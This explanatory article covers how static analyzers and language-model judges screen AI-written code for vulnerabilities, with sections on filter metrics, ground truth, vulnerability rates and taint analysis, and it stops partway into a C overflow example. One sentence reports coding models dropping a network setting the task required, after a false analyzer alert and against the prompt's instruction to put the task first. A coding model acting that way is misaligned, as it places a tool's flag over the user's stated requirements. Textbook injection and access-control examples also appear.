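# Static analyzers and language-model judges as filters for vulnerabilities in AI-written code

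## What it means to screen an assistant's code

A coding assistant is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that writes code for a developer. Some of that code contains vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use to do something the code should not allow, such as reading another customer's records. People used to catch many of these flaws in review, but generated code now enters software projects with less human review, as Lunghi, Djire and colleagues note in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026). Developers therefore rely on output filters, which check an assistant's code before anyone accepts it and then pass it, block it or flag it for attention.

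Most screening relies on two kinds of filter. A static analyzer checks the code against written security rules, while a judge is a language model that reads the code and assesses its security. The judge often comes from the same model family as the assistant, so it may miss the flaws that the assistant tends to write.

### Where a filter can act

A filter's input depends on what the assistant produces. The smallest output is a completion, a few words or lines that the editor suggests while the developer types. In a chat, the assistant returns something longer, often a function or a whole file. An assistant working as an agent edits files and runs commands by itself, and it usually delivers a pull request, a set of proposed changes that somebody reviews before merging them into the project's shared code.

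The earliest a filter can act is while the assistant is still suggesting code. In early 2023, GitHub added such a filter to its assistant Copilot. It used a language model to imitate a static analyzer, block common insecure patterns such as hard-coded passwords, and replace them with other suggestions. The filter could work on incomplete fragments, whereas an ordinary analyzer usually needs code that parses. When Lunghi and colleagues ran an ordinary analyzer after every line a model wrote, they therefore had to skip the check whenever the partial program was not yet valid. In one version of their setup, when the analyzer raised an alert, the system deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the warning to the prompt, and let the model continue from there.

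A filter can also run while an agent is working. Anthropic's *Catch security issues as Claude writes code* describes a plugin for the company's coding agent with checks at three depths. After each file edit, a simple text match looks for risky calls. At the end of each turn, a separate model call reviews everything that changed, and when the agent commits its work, a slower review also reads the surrounding code. The findings go back to the agent as instructions to fix the problem, but none of the checks blocks anything. GitHub runs the static analyzer CodeQL and a model reviewer on its own agent's code, and the agent tries to resolve the findings before it completes the pull request. In June 2026, GitHub extended the CodeQL check to agents from other companies, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, as described in *Security validation for third-party coding agents*.

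The last point is just before the merge, where the two kinds of filter currently differ in their ability to block code. GitHub's *Set code scanning merge protection* explains how an administrator can set a project to block any pull request with CodeQL alerts above a chosen severity. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests* describes a judge that covers languages CodeQL does not, but its findings cannot block a merge. Anthropic's *Code Review* also only posts comments, although a team can use the severity counts to build its own gate.

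The effect of a mistake depends on where the filter is placed. A false alarm from a blocking filter stops somebody's work, while one in an advisory comment takes a few minutes to read. A false alarm can do more damage inside an automatic loop, because the assistant may act on it. On one set of tasks, Lunghi and colleagues found that an analyzer flagged a network setting that the task explicitly required. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt instructed them to put the task first.

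### Two examples of a vulnerability

Researchers classify vulnerabilities using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of types of software weakness that the non-profit MITRE maintains. These types can be very different from one another.

MITRE's *CWE-89* covers SQL injection. Programs use SQL to query databases, and the flaw arises when a program builds a query by joining its own text to text that a user typed. MITRE's example is a page that looks up a user's own items by name. The program puts the typed name in quotation marks at the end of the query. If the user types `name' OR 'a'='a`, the first quotation mark closes the name early and the rest becomes part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition holds for every row, and the database returns everybody's items. The usual fix is a parameterized query, which keeps the command separate from the typed text.

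MITRE's *CWE-862* covers missing permission checks. Its first example is a bulletin board program that confirms the user has logged in, then displays the message whose number is in the request. It never checks whether the message was for this user, so anyone with an account can read other people's private messages by trying different numbers. A second example looks up staff records with a properly parameterized query, which prevents SQL injection, but the code still returns the records to users who have no right to see them.

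An injection flaw follows a recognisable pattern in the program's text, but a missing authorization check leaves no such pattern, so noticing it requires some idea of who should be able to see what. MITRE rates automated static analysis as having limited effectiveness against missing authorization (CWE-862), partly because tools struggle with custom permission schemes and partly because some pages are deliberately public.

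### The static analyzer and the judge

A static analyzer inspects code without running it and reports an alert wherever the code matches one of its rules. Each alert identifies the line and the rule, which usually corresponds to a CWE number. Research on AI-written code often uses Bandit, which handles only Python; Semgrep; and CodeQL, which can also follow data from one function to another. These analyzers run quickly, take little compute, and should give the same alerts on the same code as long as their version and rules don't change.

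A language-model judge is given code and asked whether it contains vulnerabilities. The answer may be a yes or no, a list of CWE numbers, or a comment on a particular line. A judge isn't limited to a fixed set of rules, so in principle it can detect a missing permission check if it sees enough of the project. It can also report a flaw that doesn't exist. Judges are also slower and more expensive than static analyzers. Anthropic says the average review in its pull-request service takes 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25.

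### How to score a filter

Suppose that a filter gives each piece of code a single verdict. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Filter flags the code | Filter passes the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code is vulnerable | True positive | False negative (a miss) |
| Code is secure | False positive (a false alarm) | True negative |

Five measures follow from the counts in these cells.

- **Recall** (r) is the share of vulnerable code that the filter flags: true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives.
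- **Miss rate** is the share of vulnerable code that the filter passes, or 1 − r.
- **False-positive rate** (f) is the share of secure code that the filter flags: false positives divided by false positives plus true negatives.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that are correct: true positives divided by all positives.
- **Prevalence** (π) is the share of all the screened code that is vulnerable.

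Writers on security tools sometimes say "false-positive rate" when they mean the share of *flags* that are false, which is one minus precision. The two numbers can be very far apart, and prevalence is the reason. Out of all the code screened, a share πr is vulnerable and flagged, and a share (1 − π)f is secure and flagged anyway. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

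Take a filter with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and give it 1,000 functions to screen:

| Prevalence | Vulnerable functions flagged | Secure functions flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 320 of 400 | 60 of 600 | 84% |
| 10% | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 47% |
| 2% | 16 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 14% |

The filter has the same recall and false-positive rate in every row. When flaws are rare, even a small error rate on the much larger amount of secure code produces more false positives than there are real flaws. Better recall barely helps. At 2% prevalence, a filter that caught every flaw would still have a precision of only 17%. To make half the flags correct at the original recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.6%.

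Axelsson made this point about alarms for network break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The paper starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

More recently, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, used financial data to test one detector of economic announcements on three pools of candidate dates, checking the results against official calendars. When every candidate was real, none of the detections was false. When 82% were real, 9% of detections were false, and when about 10% were real, 81.7% were false. Averaging the precision from the first two pools would have predicted 95.5% for the third, where it was 18.3%. The formula gave 17.7%, but it used each pool's own recall, which also varied. By the paper's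 counts, recall was 90% in one pool and roughly two thirds in the others. Recall can't be assumed constant for code either, because a filter's recall depends on which types of flaw the pool contains.

A precision figure therefore means little unless it is compared with prevalence. If a filter flags secure and vulnerable code equally often (r = f), the formula reduces to precision = π, which is what flagging at random would achieve. Lunghi and colleagues report a case where an analyzer's flags on one model's working programs had a precision of 83.3%, but 87.3% of those programs were insecure, so flagging at random would have been slightly more precise on average.

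Single-number summaries have the same problem. When prevalence is 2%, a filter that never flags anything has an *accuracy*, the share of all verdicts that are correct, of 98%. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) calls accuracy the least suitable measure for this task. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) uses it as the main measure, which is reasonable because exactly half of its test code is vulnerable. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is misleading on such a set, because a filter that flags everything gets a recall of 1.0, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

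F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, but *RealVuln* (2026) argues that recall matters more for software in production, because an attacker needs only one missed flaw. By that argument, a filter with 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate protects more code than one with 25% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. At 2% prevalence, the first would find 18 of the 20 flaws in 1,000 functions and raise 294 false alarms, while the second would find 5 and raise 49. The extra 13 flaws will be fixed only if developers read the flags, so losing trust in a noisy tool affects security, although *RealVuln* classes it as a usability problem. Axelsson, drawing on studies of operators in power stations and factories, thought that most people would lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false.

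### Where the right answers come from

All of these measures assume that somebody knows which code is really vulnerable. A study's ground truth is the set of labels it takes as correct, together with the method that produced them. These labels usually come from four sources.

Human experts can read code and label it secure or vulnerable. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had one reviewer label 1,080 programs by OpenAI's GPT-4o and a second independently label 108 of them. Agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Lunghi and colleagues had two experienced engineers label 50 programs, and the two agreed on only 33, for a kappa of 0.361. One considered 30 of the programs secure, and the other considered 17 secure. Agreement probably differed because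 Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers looked for one specified CWE in each program, whereas the engineers had to decide whether a program contained any vulnerability that an attacker could exploit in context. Checking for one flaw gives more reliable labels, but "secure" then means only that this flaw is absent, so a filter that correctly reports a different flaw may be marked wrong.

Public catalogues record confirmed vulnerabilities in real software, often with the change that fixed them. Datasets such as Big-Vul and CVEFixes draw on these records, and a study can treat the code before the fix as vulnerable and the code after it as secure. The flaws are real, but humans wrote most of the code. The survey by Firouzi and Ghafari also found that research on detecting vulnerabilities concentrates on C and C++, while research on the security of generated code mostly uses Python. Results from one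 do not transfer easily to the other.

**Exploit tests** run the program and attack it. BaxBench, a set of tasks that ask for the server side of a web application, counts an application as insecure if at least one of its prepared attacks succeeds. An application that resists them all may still be vulnerable to other attacks, or may have resisted only because it is broken. When Lunghi and colleagues gave analyzer alerts to one model on BaxBench, the share of applications successfully attacked fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked at all also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%. They therefore count a program as a success only if it is both functional and secure.

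The easiest way to label generated code as secure or vulnerable is to run a static analyzer and accept its alerts as the truth, and this is very common. Firouzi and Ghafari list nine 2025 studies of generated code. Eight used static analyzers for evaluation, and four of those involved no human inspection. An analyzer can be close to the correct overall rate and still be wrong about many individual programs. Semgrep classed 60% of Firouzi and Ghafari's samples as secure, almost the same as the human figure of 61%, but only 65% of its verdicts matched the human labels.

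This last method is close to useless for comparing filters. An analyzer scored against its own alerts has perfect recall and perfect precision by construction. A judge's findings count as false positives when they are real flaws outside the analyzer's rules, and as correct when they repeat the analyzer's mistakes. Nobody can detect the problem from the labels alone because, as Huang and colleagues point out, a dataset defined by a detector contains nothing to distinguish the detector's false positives from its true positives.

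Lunghi and colleagues compared code that models wrote with an analyzer's guidance against code written without it, on tasks where analyzers raise many alerts. Guidance brought a significant improvement in all 12 comparisons when they counted working programs free of alerts, but in only 2 when they used an independent measure of security.

Their independent measure was itself a language-model judge. Its verdicts matched those of each of the two engineers more often (74% and 72% of the time) than the engineers' verdicts matched each other (66%). This is a sensible way to score analyzers but would be a poor way to score other judges, because code with a flaw that language models in general miss would count as secure in the ground truth, and no judge would lose points for missing the flaw.

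## How often assistants write vulnerable code

Published estimates of the share of AI-written code that is vulnerable range from under 6% to over 60%. A filter's precision depends on this share. The example filter from the previous section, with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, would have a precision of about a third at the low end and more than 90% at the high end. Much of the variation between estimates comes from how researchers chose the tasks and decided which programs were vulnerable.

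### The first studies

The best-known figure is that about 40% of Copilot's programs were vulnerable. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), one of the earliest studies of the subject, reported it. The researchers wrote three scenarios for each of 18 weaknesses from MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous. Each scenario was a short, unfinished program, such as a web page that should remove an email address from a mailing list, and a naive completion could contain the weakness. They asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each scenario, discarded those that would not compile, and checked the rest for only that weakness, using CodeQL where possible and reading the code themselves otherwise.

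These 54 scenarios produced 1,084 valid programs, of which 477 (44%) were vulnerable. Two smaller experiments brought the totals to 89 scenarios and 1,689 programs. One varied the wording and context of a single SQL task, and 37% of its programs were vulnerable. The other asked for hardware designs, and 28% of those were vulnerable.

Pearce and colleagues were cautious about labelling programs vulnerable. If Copilot assembled an SQL query unsafely but stopped before sending it to the database, they counted the program as secure. They also ignored any flaw other than the one the scenario targeted. But they designed every scenario to invite a particular mistake, so the 40% figure is not an estimate for a developer's ordinary code. The figure also comes from an August 2021 preview release built on OpenAI's Codex model, which is many generations behind current assistants.

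In the SQL experiment, completions tended to match the safety of the database code already in the file, a result that probably still matters. With the standard prompt, 6 of 25 completions were open to injection. When the file already contained another database function that was written safely, none of the 18 completions were vulnerable. When that function was unsafe, 17 of 18 were.

In *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023), Fu, Liang and colleagues studied AI-written code that people had kept. They searched for Python and JavaScript files whose comments or project descriptions credited an assistant, and ended up with 733, nearly all from Copilot. They ran CodeQL and a second analyzer on each file, looking for every type of weakness the analyzers' rules covered. After removing false alarms by hand, they found weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python files and 24.2%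 of the JavaScript files.

The developers chose these tasks for their own purposes, so the figures reflect everyday prevalence better than Copilot's results on scenarios built around a weakness. But the sample is unusual because it includes only people who announced that they had used an assistant, and most of the projects were small and had few followers. Whole files, which had a median length of 74 lines, also have more room for flaws than short completions.

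Developers had accepted all of this code. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers mainly check whether code works and tend to trust code that runs. But these developers might not have written safer code alone. Fu and colleagues cite a user study by Sandoval and colleagues as evidence that working with an assistant introduces no new security risks.

### Rates in 2026

Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, has tested new models several times since July 2025. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the 80 tasks it uses, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment, and either secure or insecure code would work. The prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode then runs its own static analyzer on the answer.

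In the first edition, Veracode found that models introduced a flaw in 45% of tasks. A year later, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported an average pass rate of 56%, almost unchanged, although nearly all the code now compiled. In the latest update, published on October 29, 2026, Veracode (2026) reported an average pass rate of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

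Veracode described 73% as a record, up from a previous high of 68%. But Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, so the best score rose by one percentage point in a year. The average is also hard to interpret, because adding stronger models to the test can raise it without any one model improving. Vonk (2026) pointed out in a personal blog post, *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October.

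Vonk also gives the pass rates for each weakness:

| Weakness | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

Cross-site scripting happens when a web page includes a user's text without neutralizing it, which lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser. Log injection happens when a user's text reaches a log file unfiltered, so an attacker can forge entries. According to Veracode, the split arises because a model can avoid the first two weaknesses by using a familiar safe pattern, but has to follow data through the program to avoid the other two. Vonk adds that cross-site scripting often has a simple fix too, such as a function that inserts plain text into a page, and that this may be why it was the only category to improve.

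The four October rates average 50.4%, well below the headline figure of 62%, and Vonk found no explanation in Veracode's post. If the test still has equal numbers of tasks for each weakness, as it did in the spring, the two figures should match. The spring results have a similar gap, with 49% for the four weaknesses and 55% overall. Perhaps the breakdowns cover a wider set of models. Until Veracode publishes the calculation, the six-point rise is weak evidence that assistants have become safer. Veracode also has a commercial interest in these results. According to Vonk, the October post concludes that a mid-range model with Veracode's scanner beats a top model without it.

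Han and colleagues measured the rate with tests instead of a scanner. They gave six open-weight models, which anyone can download, 173 tasks from two benchmarks, CWEval and SecCodeBench, and ran separate tests to check whether each program worked and whether it was secure. Depending on the model, between 13.2% and 35.6% of the working programs failed a security test on CWEval, and between 42.6% and 61.3% failed one on SecCodeBench. They left out closed models such as GPT and Gemini, which don't reveal their full reasoning, so these figures don't cover the strongest assistants.

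A model's reasoning can mention a security risk that its code doesn't prevent. In one run, a model had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix that the user supplied. Its reasoning listed # and ? as characters that should make a prefix invalid, but the check it wrote rejected only slashes and empty text. If a user entered `evil.com#`, the program would contact evil.com instead of the trusted domain, because # ends the part of an address that names the server. Among working programs for which the model's reasoning mentioned security, between 5.4% and 61.1% failed the security tests, depending on the model and benchmark.

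### Comparison with human code

A 40% failure rate would be less alarming if people failed as often on the same work. The largest direct comparison is *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, which Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori published in August 2025. They took about 507,000 functions that people had written for public GitHub projects and obtained a version of each from three models, which worked from the function's written description. They then ran Semgrep's security rules on all four versions. The table gives the share of functions with at least one alert.

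| | Human | ChatGPT | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |

The models had a higher rate than humans in every comparison, although the difference was tiny for Qwen2.5-Coder in Python. They also wrote much shorter functions, averaging 4.5 to 6.9 lines in Python against 12.7 for humans, so the gap per line is larger than the gap in the table. DeepSeek-Coder returned nothing for 19,612 of the Python functions, and an empty answer can't trigger an alert. Excluding those functions, its Python rate would be 8.6%.

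Some features of the design favour the human code. It came from popular public projects, where somebody may already have found and fixed a flaw, whereas each model got one attempt and couldn't see the surrounding project. The comparison also depends on the choice of rules. About half of all the alerts on human Python code were for failing to check for unusual conditions (CWE-754), which is often less serious than an injection flaw. The models are also old. ChatGPT was running GPT-3.5 from April 2023, and the other two models had around 33 billion parameters, so the results don't show how today's assistants compare with people.

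### Why the rates differ

| Study | Code | Share vulnerable | How the researchers decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pearce and colleagues | Copilot's completions of scenarios built around a weakness | 40% | CodeQL or reading by hand |
| Fu and colleagues | Files on GitHub that credit an assistant | 24–30% | Two analyzers, with false alarms removed by hand |
| Cotroneo and colleagues | Functions written from descriptions by three older models | 6–20% | Semgrep |
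| Veracode, October 2026 | Tasks with a secure and an insecure solution | 38% | Its own analyzer |
| Han and colleagues, CWEval | Working programs by six open-weight models | 13–36% | Security tests |
| Han and colleagues, SecCodeBench | Working programs by the same six models | 43–61% | Security tests |

How often assistants write vulnerable code depends heavily on the tasks they are given. Most of the functions that Cotroneo and colleagues collected probably never involve a database, a password or a web page, so there was little opportunity for a serious flaw. Pearce and colleagues and Veracode used only tasks where a serious flaw was possible. Results also differ widely between benchmarks designed to test security. Each of the six models that Han and colleagues tested failed between 1.7 and 3.2 times as often on SecCodeBench as on CWEval.

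The rate of vulnerable code also varies by programming language. In October, models passed 31% of Veracode's Java tasks, against 57% to 64% in the other three languages. Veracode suspects that the models learned from a lot of Java code that predates modern security practices. In the 2021 study, half of Copilot's C programs were vulnerable, compared with 38% of its Python programs. Java isn't necessarily harder to write safely, since human-written Java functions triggered fewer alerts than human-written Python functions in the comparison by Cotroneo and colleagues.

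Newer models write more secure code, but the improvement is smaller than their progress in coding ability would suggest. Veracode's average score rose by about seven points in 15 months, while the gap between the best and worst models in October was nearly 30 points. Choosing a different model can therefore make more difference to how often a team gets vulnerable code than waiting a year for the average to improve would have.

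The largest uncertainty is which programs are actually vulnerable. Even when an analyzer gets the overall rate right, as Semgrep did for Firouzi and Ghafari, it can mislabel many individual programs. Results for particular weaknesses are even less stable. In the 2021 scenarios, 58% of the programs for SQL injection were vulnerable, compared with 19% of those for cross-site scripting. In Veracode's October results, the order is reversed, with 16% of answers failing for SQL injection and 82% for cross-site scripting.

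Different models and tasks may explain some of that reversal, but the labelling rules could explain much of it. In one of the 2021 scenarios, Copilot's top-ranked answer passed a visitor's name to a function that fills in a page template, which may or may not neutralize any code in the name. Pearce and colleagues marked the program as secure because it wasn't definitely vulnerable. Under a stricter rule, the same program would have been marked as vulnerable.

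### Flaws that recur and flaws that depend on the application

Injection flaws appear in almost every study. In 2021, 55 of the 66 programs in which Copilot had to build an operating-system command let users insert their own commands (CWE-78). Cotroneo and colleagues found the same weakness three to six times as often in the models' Python functions as in human-written ones. Code injection and cross-site scripting were among the most frequent weaknesses in the GitHub files that Fu and colleagues examined, as were predictable random numbers (CWE-330).

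Assistants also often handle secrets carelessly. About a third of Copilot's programs in the relevant 2021 scenarios contained hard-coded credentials. DeepSeek-Coder's Java functions triggered about 30,000 alerts for writing sensitive information to a log file, compared with about 3,700 for the human-written versions.

Other flaws depend on what the application is for. Pearce and colleagues included four weaknesses of this kind and marked all of the programs by hand:

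| Weakness | Example of a request to Copilot | Vulnerable programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poorly protected credentials (CWE-522) | Register a user and store a hashed password | 40 of 61 |
| Dangerous file uploads (CWE-434) | Accept only PDF files | 32 of 63 |
| Exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200) | Show only the last four digits of a social security number | 20 of 57 |
| Missing authentication (CWE-306) | Create a page for administrators only | 16 of 55 |

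Which files are dangerous and which details are private depends on the application. Here, the prompt usually stated the requirement, such as by telling Copilot that the page was for administrators. In ordinary work, that fact might be in another file or not written down at all. The rate of 16 in 55 is therefore probably too optimistic for cases where the assistant has to work out who should have access.

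The 2021 scenarios cover 18 weaknesses and Veracode covers four, but neither set includes missing authorization (CWE-862), the flaw that let the bulletin board's users read each other's messages. The studies with the most quoted rates therefore provide very little evidence about how often assistants omit a permission check.

### The circularity of scanner-based rates

This gap likely exists because permission checks are hard to score automatically. Fu and colleagues, Cotroneo and colleagues and Veracode all relied on static analyzers to find vulnerabilities, so they counted code as secure if no rule covered its flaws.

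Pearce and colleagues' 2021 study gives counts for each scenario, which allow a rough estimate of how much this can matter. CodeQL marked 40 of the 54 software scenarios, and the researchers marked the other 14 by hand. Programs in the hand-marked scenarios were vulnerable slightly more often (130 of 270, or 48%) than those in the CodeQL-marked scenarios (347 of 814, or 43%). If the researchers had used CodeQL alone and treated the hand-marked programs as secure, they would have missed 130 of the 477 vulnerable programs, or 27%. The true number missed could be higher, since they looked for only one weakness in each program.

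The analyzer also influenced the choice of tasks. Pearce and colleagues took 28 of the 54 scenarios from CodeQL's own examples and documentation because CodeQL could already check the results. More than half of the scenarios therefore represent mistakes for which somebody had already written a rule.

Fu and colleagues removed false alarms by hand but didn't search the files without alerts for missed flaws, so their 29.5% is more likely to be too low than too high. For Veracode and for Cotroneo and colleagues, the direction of the error is unknown, because false alarms push the rate up while missed flaws push it down. Veracode's pass rate for log injection, for example, stays near 12% through every generation of models. This could mean that models never learned to avoid the flaw, or that the analyzer's rule is strict enough to flag a lot of harmless code. Human labels for a sample of the answers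 would help to distinguish these explanations, but the published summaries don't include any.

Security tests like those Han and colleagues ran don't depend on an analyzer's rules, but they are harder to write. That may be why the two benchmarks together supplied only 173 tasks, while Semgrep was run on half a million functions.

The main danger in choosing a filter is treating a scanner-based rate as a measure of all the flaws to be caught. Veracode's 38% is the share of tasks on which its analyzer raised an alert. If a team used the same analyzer to block every answer it flagged, the measured rate would fall to zero, even if the remaining code had no permission checks.

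## How a static analyzer examines code

A static analyzer can report a flaw only if one of its rules describes it. Its results also depend on how much of the program it can reconstruct before it applies the rules, and code from an assistant often has gaps. Suppose a developer asks an assistant for a web page that returns an invoice by its number, and gets this Python code:

```python
import sqlite3
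from flask import Flask, jsonify, request
from flask_login import login_required

app = Flask(__name__)

@app.route("/invoice")
@login_required
def show_invoice():
    number = request.args.get("number", "")
    query = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = " + number
    cursor = sqlite3.connect("billing.db").cursor()
    cursor.execute(query)
    return jsonify(cursor.fetchone())
```

Flask is a web framework, and `@login_required` blocks anyone who hasn't logged in. The code works but has two flaws. It joins the number from the web request directly onto an SQL query, which allows SQL injection (CWE-89). It also never checks that the invoice belongs to the user requesting it (CWE-862).

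### From text to alert

The analyzer first parses the code into a syntax tree, which records how the parts of the program nest inside one another. In this function's tree, the assignment to `query` contains a `+` operation with a fixed string on one side and the variable `number` on the other. Some analyzers apply their rules at this point, while others first build two more structures.

A control flow graph shows the orders in which the statements can run. Here they run straight from top to bottom. If the developer added a check that rejected anything except digits, the graph would split at the check, and only the branch for valid numbers would reach the database. An analyzer needs this information to determine that the check makes the query safe.

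A data flow graph shows where values can go. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* explains that an expression appears in this graph because it has a value when the program runs, while an `if` statement appears only in the syntax tree. An edge joins two points if a value can pass from one to the other, for example from `query` to the call that executes it.

CodeQL stores the syntax tree and both graphs in a database, and its rules are queries on that database. According to GitHub's *About CodeQL*, the tool reads Python and other interpreted languages directly from the source files. For compiled languages such as C, it monitors the normal build and collects information about each file as the compiler processes it.

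The last step turns each match into an alert with a message and a location. Some alerts give two locations, one where the data enters and one where it does harm, according to GitHub's *CodeQL glossary*. The rule's author attaches the CWE number as a tag, and a rule can have several.

A single alert can carry several CWE numbers, which can inflate a count of weaknesses. In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) ran CodeQL on 20 sets of C and C++ programs written by ten older models. Within each set, the counts for CWE-22, CWE-23, CWE-36 and CWE-73 are identical, presumably because the same alerts carried all four numbers. CodeQL found 37 different weaknesses in the programs written without a security prompt, but these probably represent fewer than 37 kinds of mistake.

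### How a taint rule finds the SQL flaw

Taint analysis traces untrusted input from where it enters a program (the source) to an operation where it could do harm (the sink). GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 1* (2023) gives web request parameters and command-line arguments as typical sources. Its examples of sinks include a database cursor's `execute()` function and Python's `eval()`, which runs a string as code.

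Ordinary data flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same. If a program sets `y = x + 1`, the analysis stops at `x`, because `y` holds a different value. Taint analysis adds edges for steps like this, which derive one value from another. The invoice page needs such an edge, because joining the number to the query creates a new string.

| Step | Code | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `request.args.get("number", "")` | Source: a user controls this text |
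| 2 | `number = ...` | The text passes unchanged into a variable |
| 3 | `"SELECT ... = " + number` | Taint step: the new string contains the user's text |
| 4 | `cursor.execute(query)` | Sink: the database runs the string as a command |

The path is unbroken, so it matches the CodeQL rule `py/sql-injection`. GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* describes this rule, tags it with CWE-89 and rates its precision as high. A developer who opens the alert can follow the path through the code.

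A taint rule also needs a way to recognise safe code. Semgrep's *Taint analysis* describes rules that list sanitizers, which are operations that make tainted data harmless, alongside the sources and sinks. A rule's author could list conversion to an integer as a sanitizer, for example. The usual fix, a parameterized query, removes the tainted path instead:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = ?", (number,))
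```

The number is now a separate argument, and the first argument, the sink, is a fixed string. No user text reaches the sink, so the alert disappears.

### Why the missing ownership check raises no alert

The corrected line still returns anybody's invoice. A fully secure version would add a condition:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = ? AND owner = ?",
               (number, current_user.id))
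```

Both versions pass values safely to a fixed query, so a taint rule treats them alike. The page is meant to send the requested number to the database, so a rule against doing that would rule out the page itself. The flaw is a missing comparison, which a public product catalogue would be right to omit.

A rule for this flaw would have to establish that no adequate check exists anywhere. The check could be in the query, as above, in a shared function, in a line above the endpoint such as `@login_required`, or in the database's settings. The rule would also have to distinguish a check that the user has logged in, which this page has, from a check that the user owns the invoice.

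Rules can work where a framework gives permission checks a standard form. MITRE notes that static analysis can detect commonly used authorization libraries and read some configuration files. CodeQL has a rule for almost exactly this flaw in C# web applications. GitHub's *Insecure Direct Object Reference* gives the example of a function that edits a comment by its ID without checking the author. It lists several acceptable fixes, including comparing the author with the current user, calling the framework's authorization service, and marking the function as restricted to administrators. GitHub rates the rule's precision as medium and includes it only in its extended query sets.

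That rule doesn't apply to the Python page. A team could write its own rule requiring every query on the `invoices` table to include an owner, but somebody on the team would have to decide and write down who should have access, because an analyzer's standard rules can't specify that.

Static analyzers have other gaps in coverage besides missing authorization. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) compares assistants on the 25 weaknesses that MITRE ranks as most dangerous. CodeQL covered only some of them, so the study also used GPT-4o to look for vulnerabilities.

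### Pattern matching in Bandit, Semgrep and CodeShield

Many analyzers apply simpler rules than CodeQL's. Bandit, for example, runs a set of small plugins on the syntax tree of a Python program. One plugin, described in Bandit's *B608*, looks for SQL-like strings that the program assembles from parts. It would flag the assignment to `query` on the invoice page without checking whether `number` came from a user. Bandit would still raise the alert if the program set `number` to a fixed value, although there would be nothing to exploit.

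Bandit reports such strings at low confidence, so a filter can easily remove the alert. Lunghi and colleagues, for example, kept only Bandit alerts of medium or higher severity and confidence, so they would have discarded this one.

Semgrep's basic rules look like the code they are meant to find, with placeholders for the parts that vary. The matching goes a little beyond the text; in Semgrep's example, a search for `2` also matches `x = 1; y = x + 1`. Semgrep can also run taint rules, but its *Perform cross-file analysis* says that the free Community Edition follows data only within a single function. The paid product follows data between functions by default and can follow it between files. A study that reports results for "Semgrep" may therefore have tested a much weaker analysis than the one the company sells.

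On the invoice page, the source and the sink are in the same function, so a taint rule in the free edition could connect them. CodeQL has an advantage when a program splits the work between functions. The table shows how each tool should respond to variations of the page, based on the tools' documentation and assuming Semgrep has a suitable taint rule.

| Version of the invoice page | Bandit's B608 | Free Semgrep, taint rule | CodeQL |
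| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As written | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| A second function builds the query and runs it | Alert | No alert | Alert |
| The number is a fixed value in the program | False alarm | No alert | No alert |
| Parameterized query without an owner | No alert | No alert | No alert |

Following data across a whole program takes more time and computing power, so GitHub advises people who write such rules to define sources and sinks narrowly.

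Meta built CodeShield specifically for code that language models write. It combines Semgrep rules with regular expressions (patterns for matching text) and covers eight programming languages and more than 50 CWEs. A fast first layer scans all the code and sends anything suspicious to a more thorough second layer. The second layer can correct the first layer's false alarms but not its misses, because it never receives code that the first layer passed.

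CodeShield's rules come from Meta's Insecure Code Detector, which *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) describes as detecting insecure coding practices rather than specific vulnerabilities. A CodeShield alert can therefore be correct by the tool's own standard even if an attacker could not exploit the code. This complicates comparisons with tools that try to trace a path from a source to a sink.

### An arithmetic flaw and constraint solving

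Some flaws depend on the size of a number. The following C function reads `n` integers from a file into memory:

```c
int *read_ints(int fd, unsigned int n) {
    int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
    for (unsigned int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        read(fd, &buf[i], sizeof(int));
    return buf;
}
```

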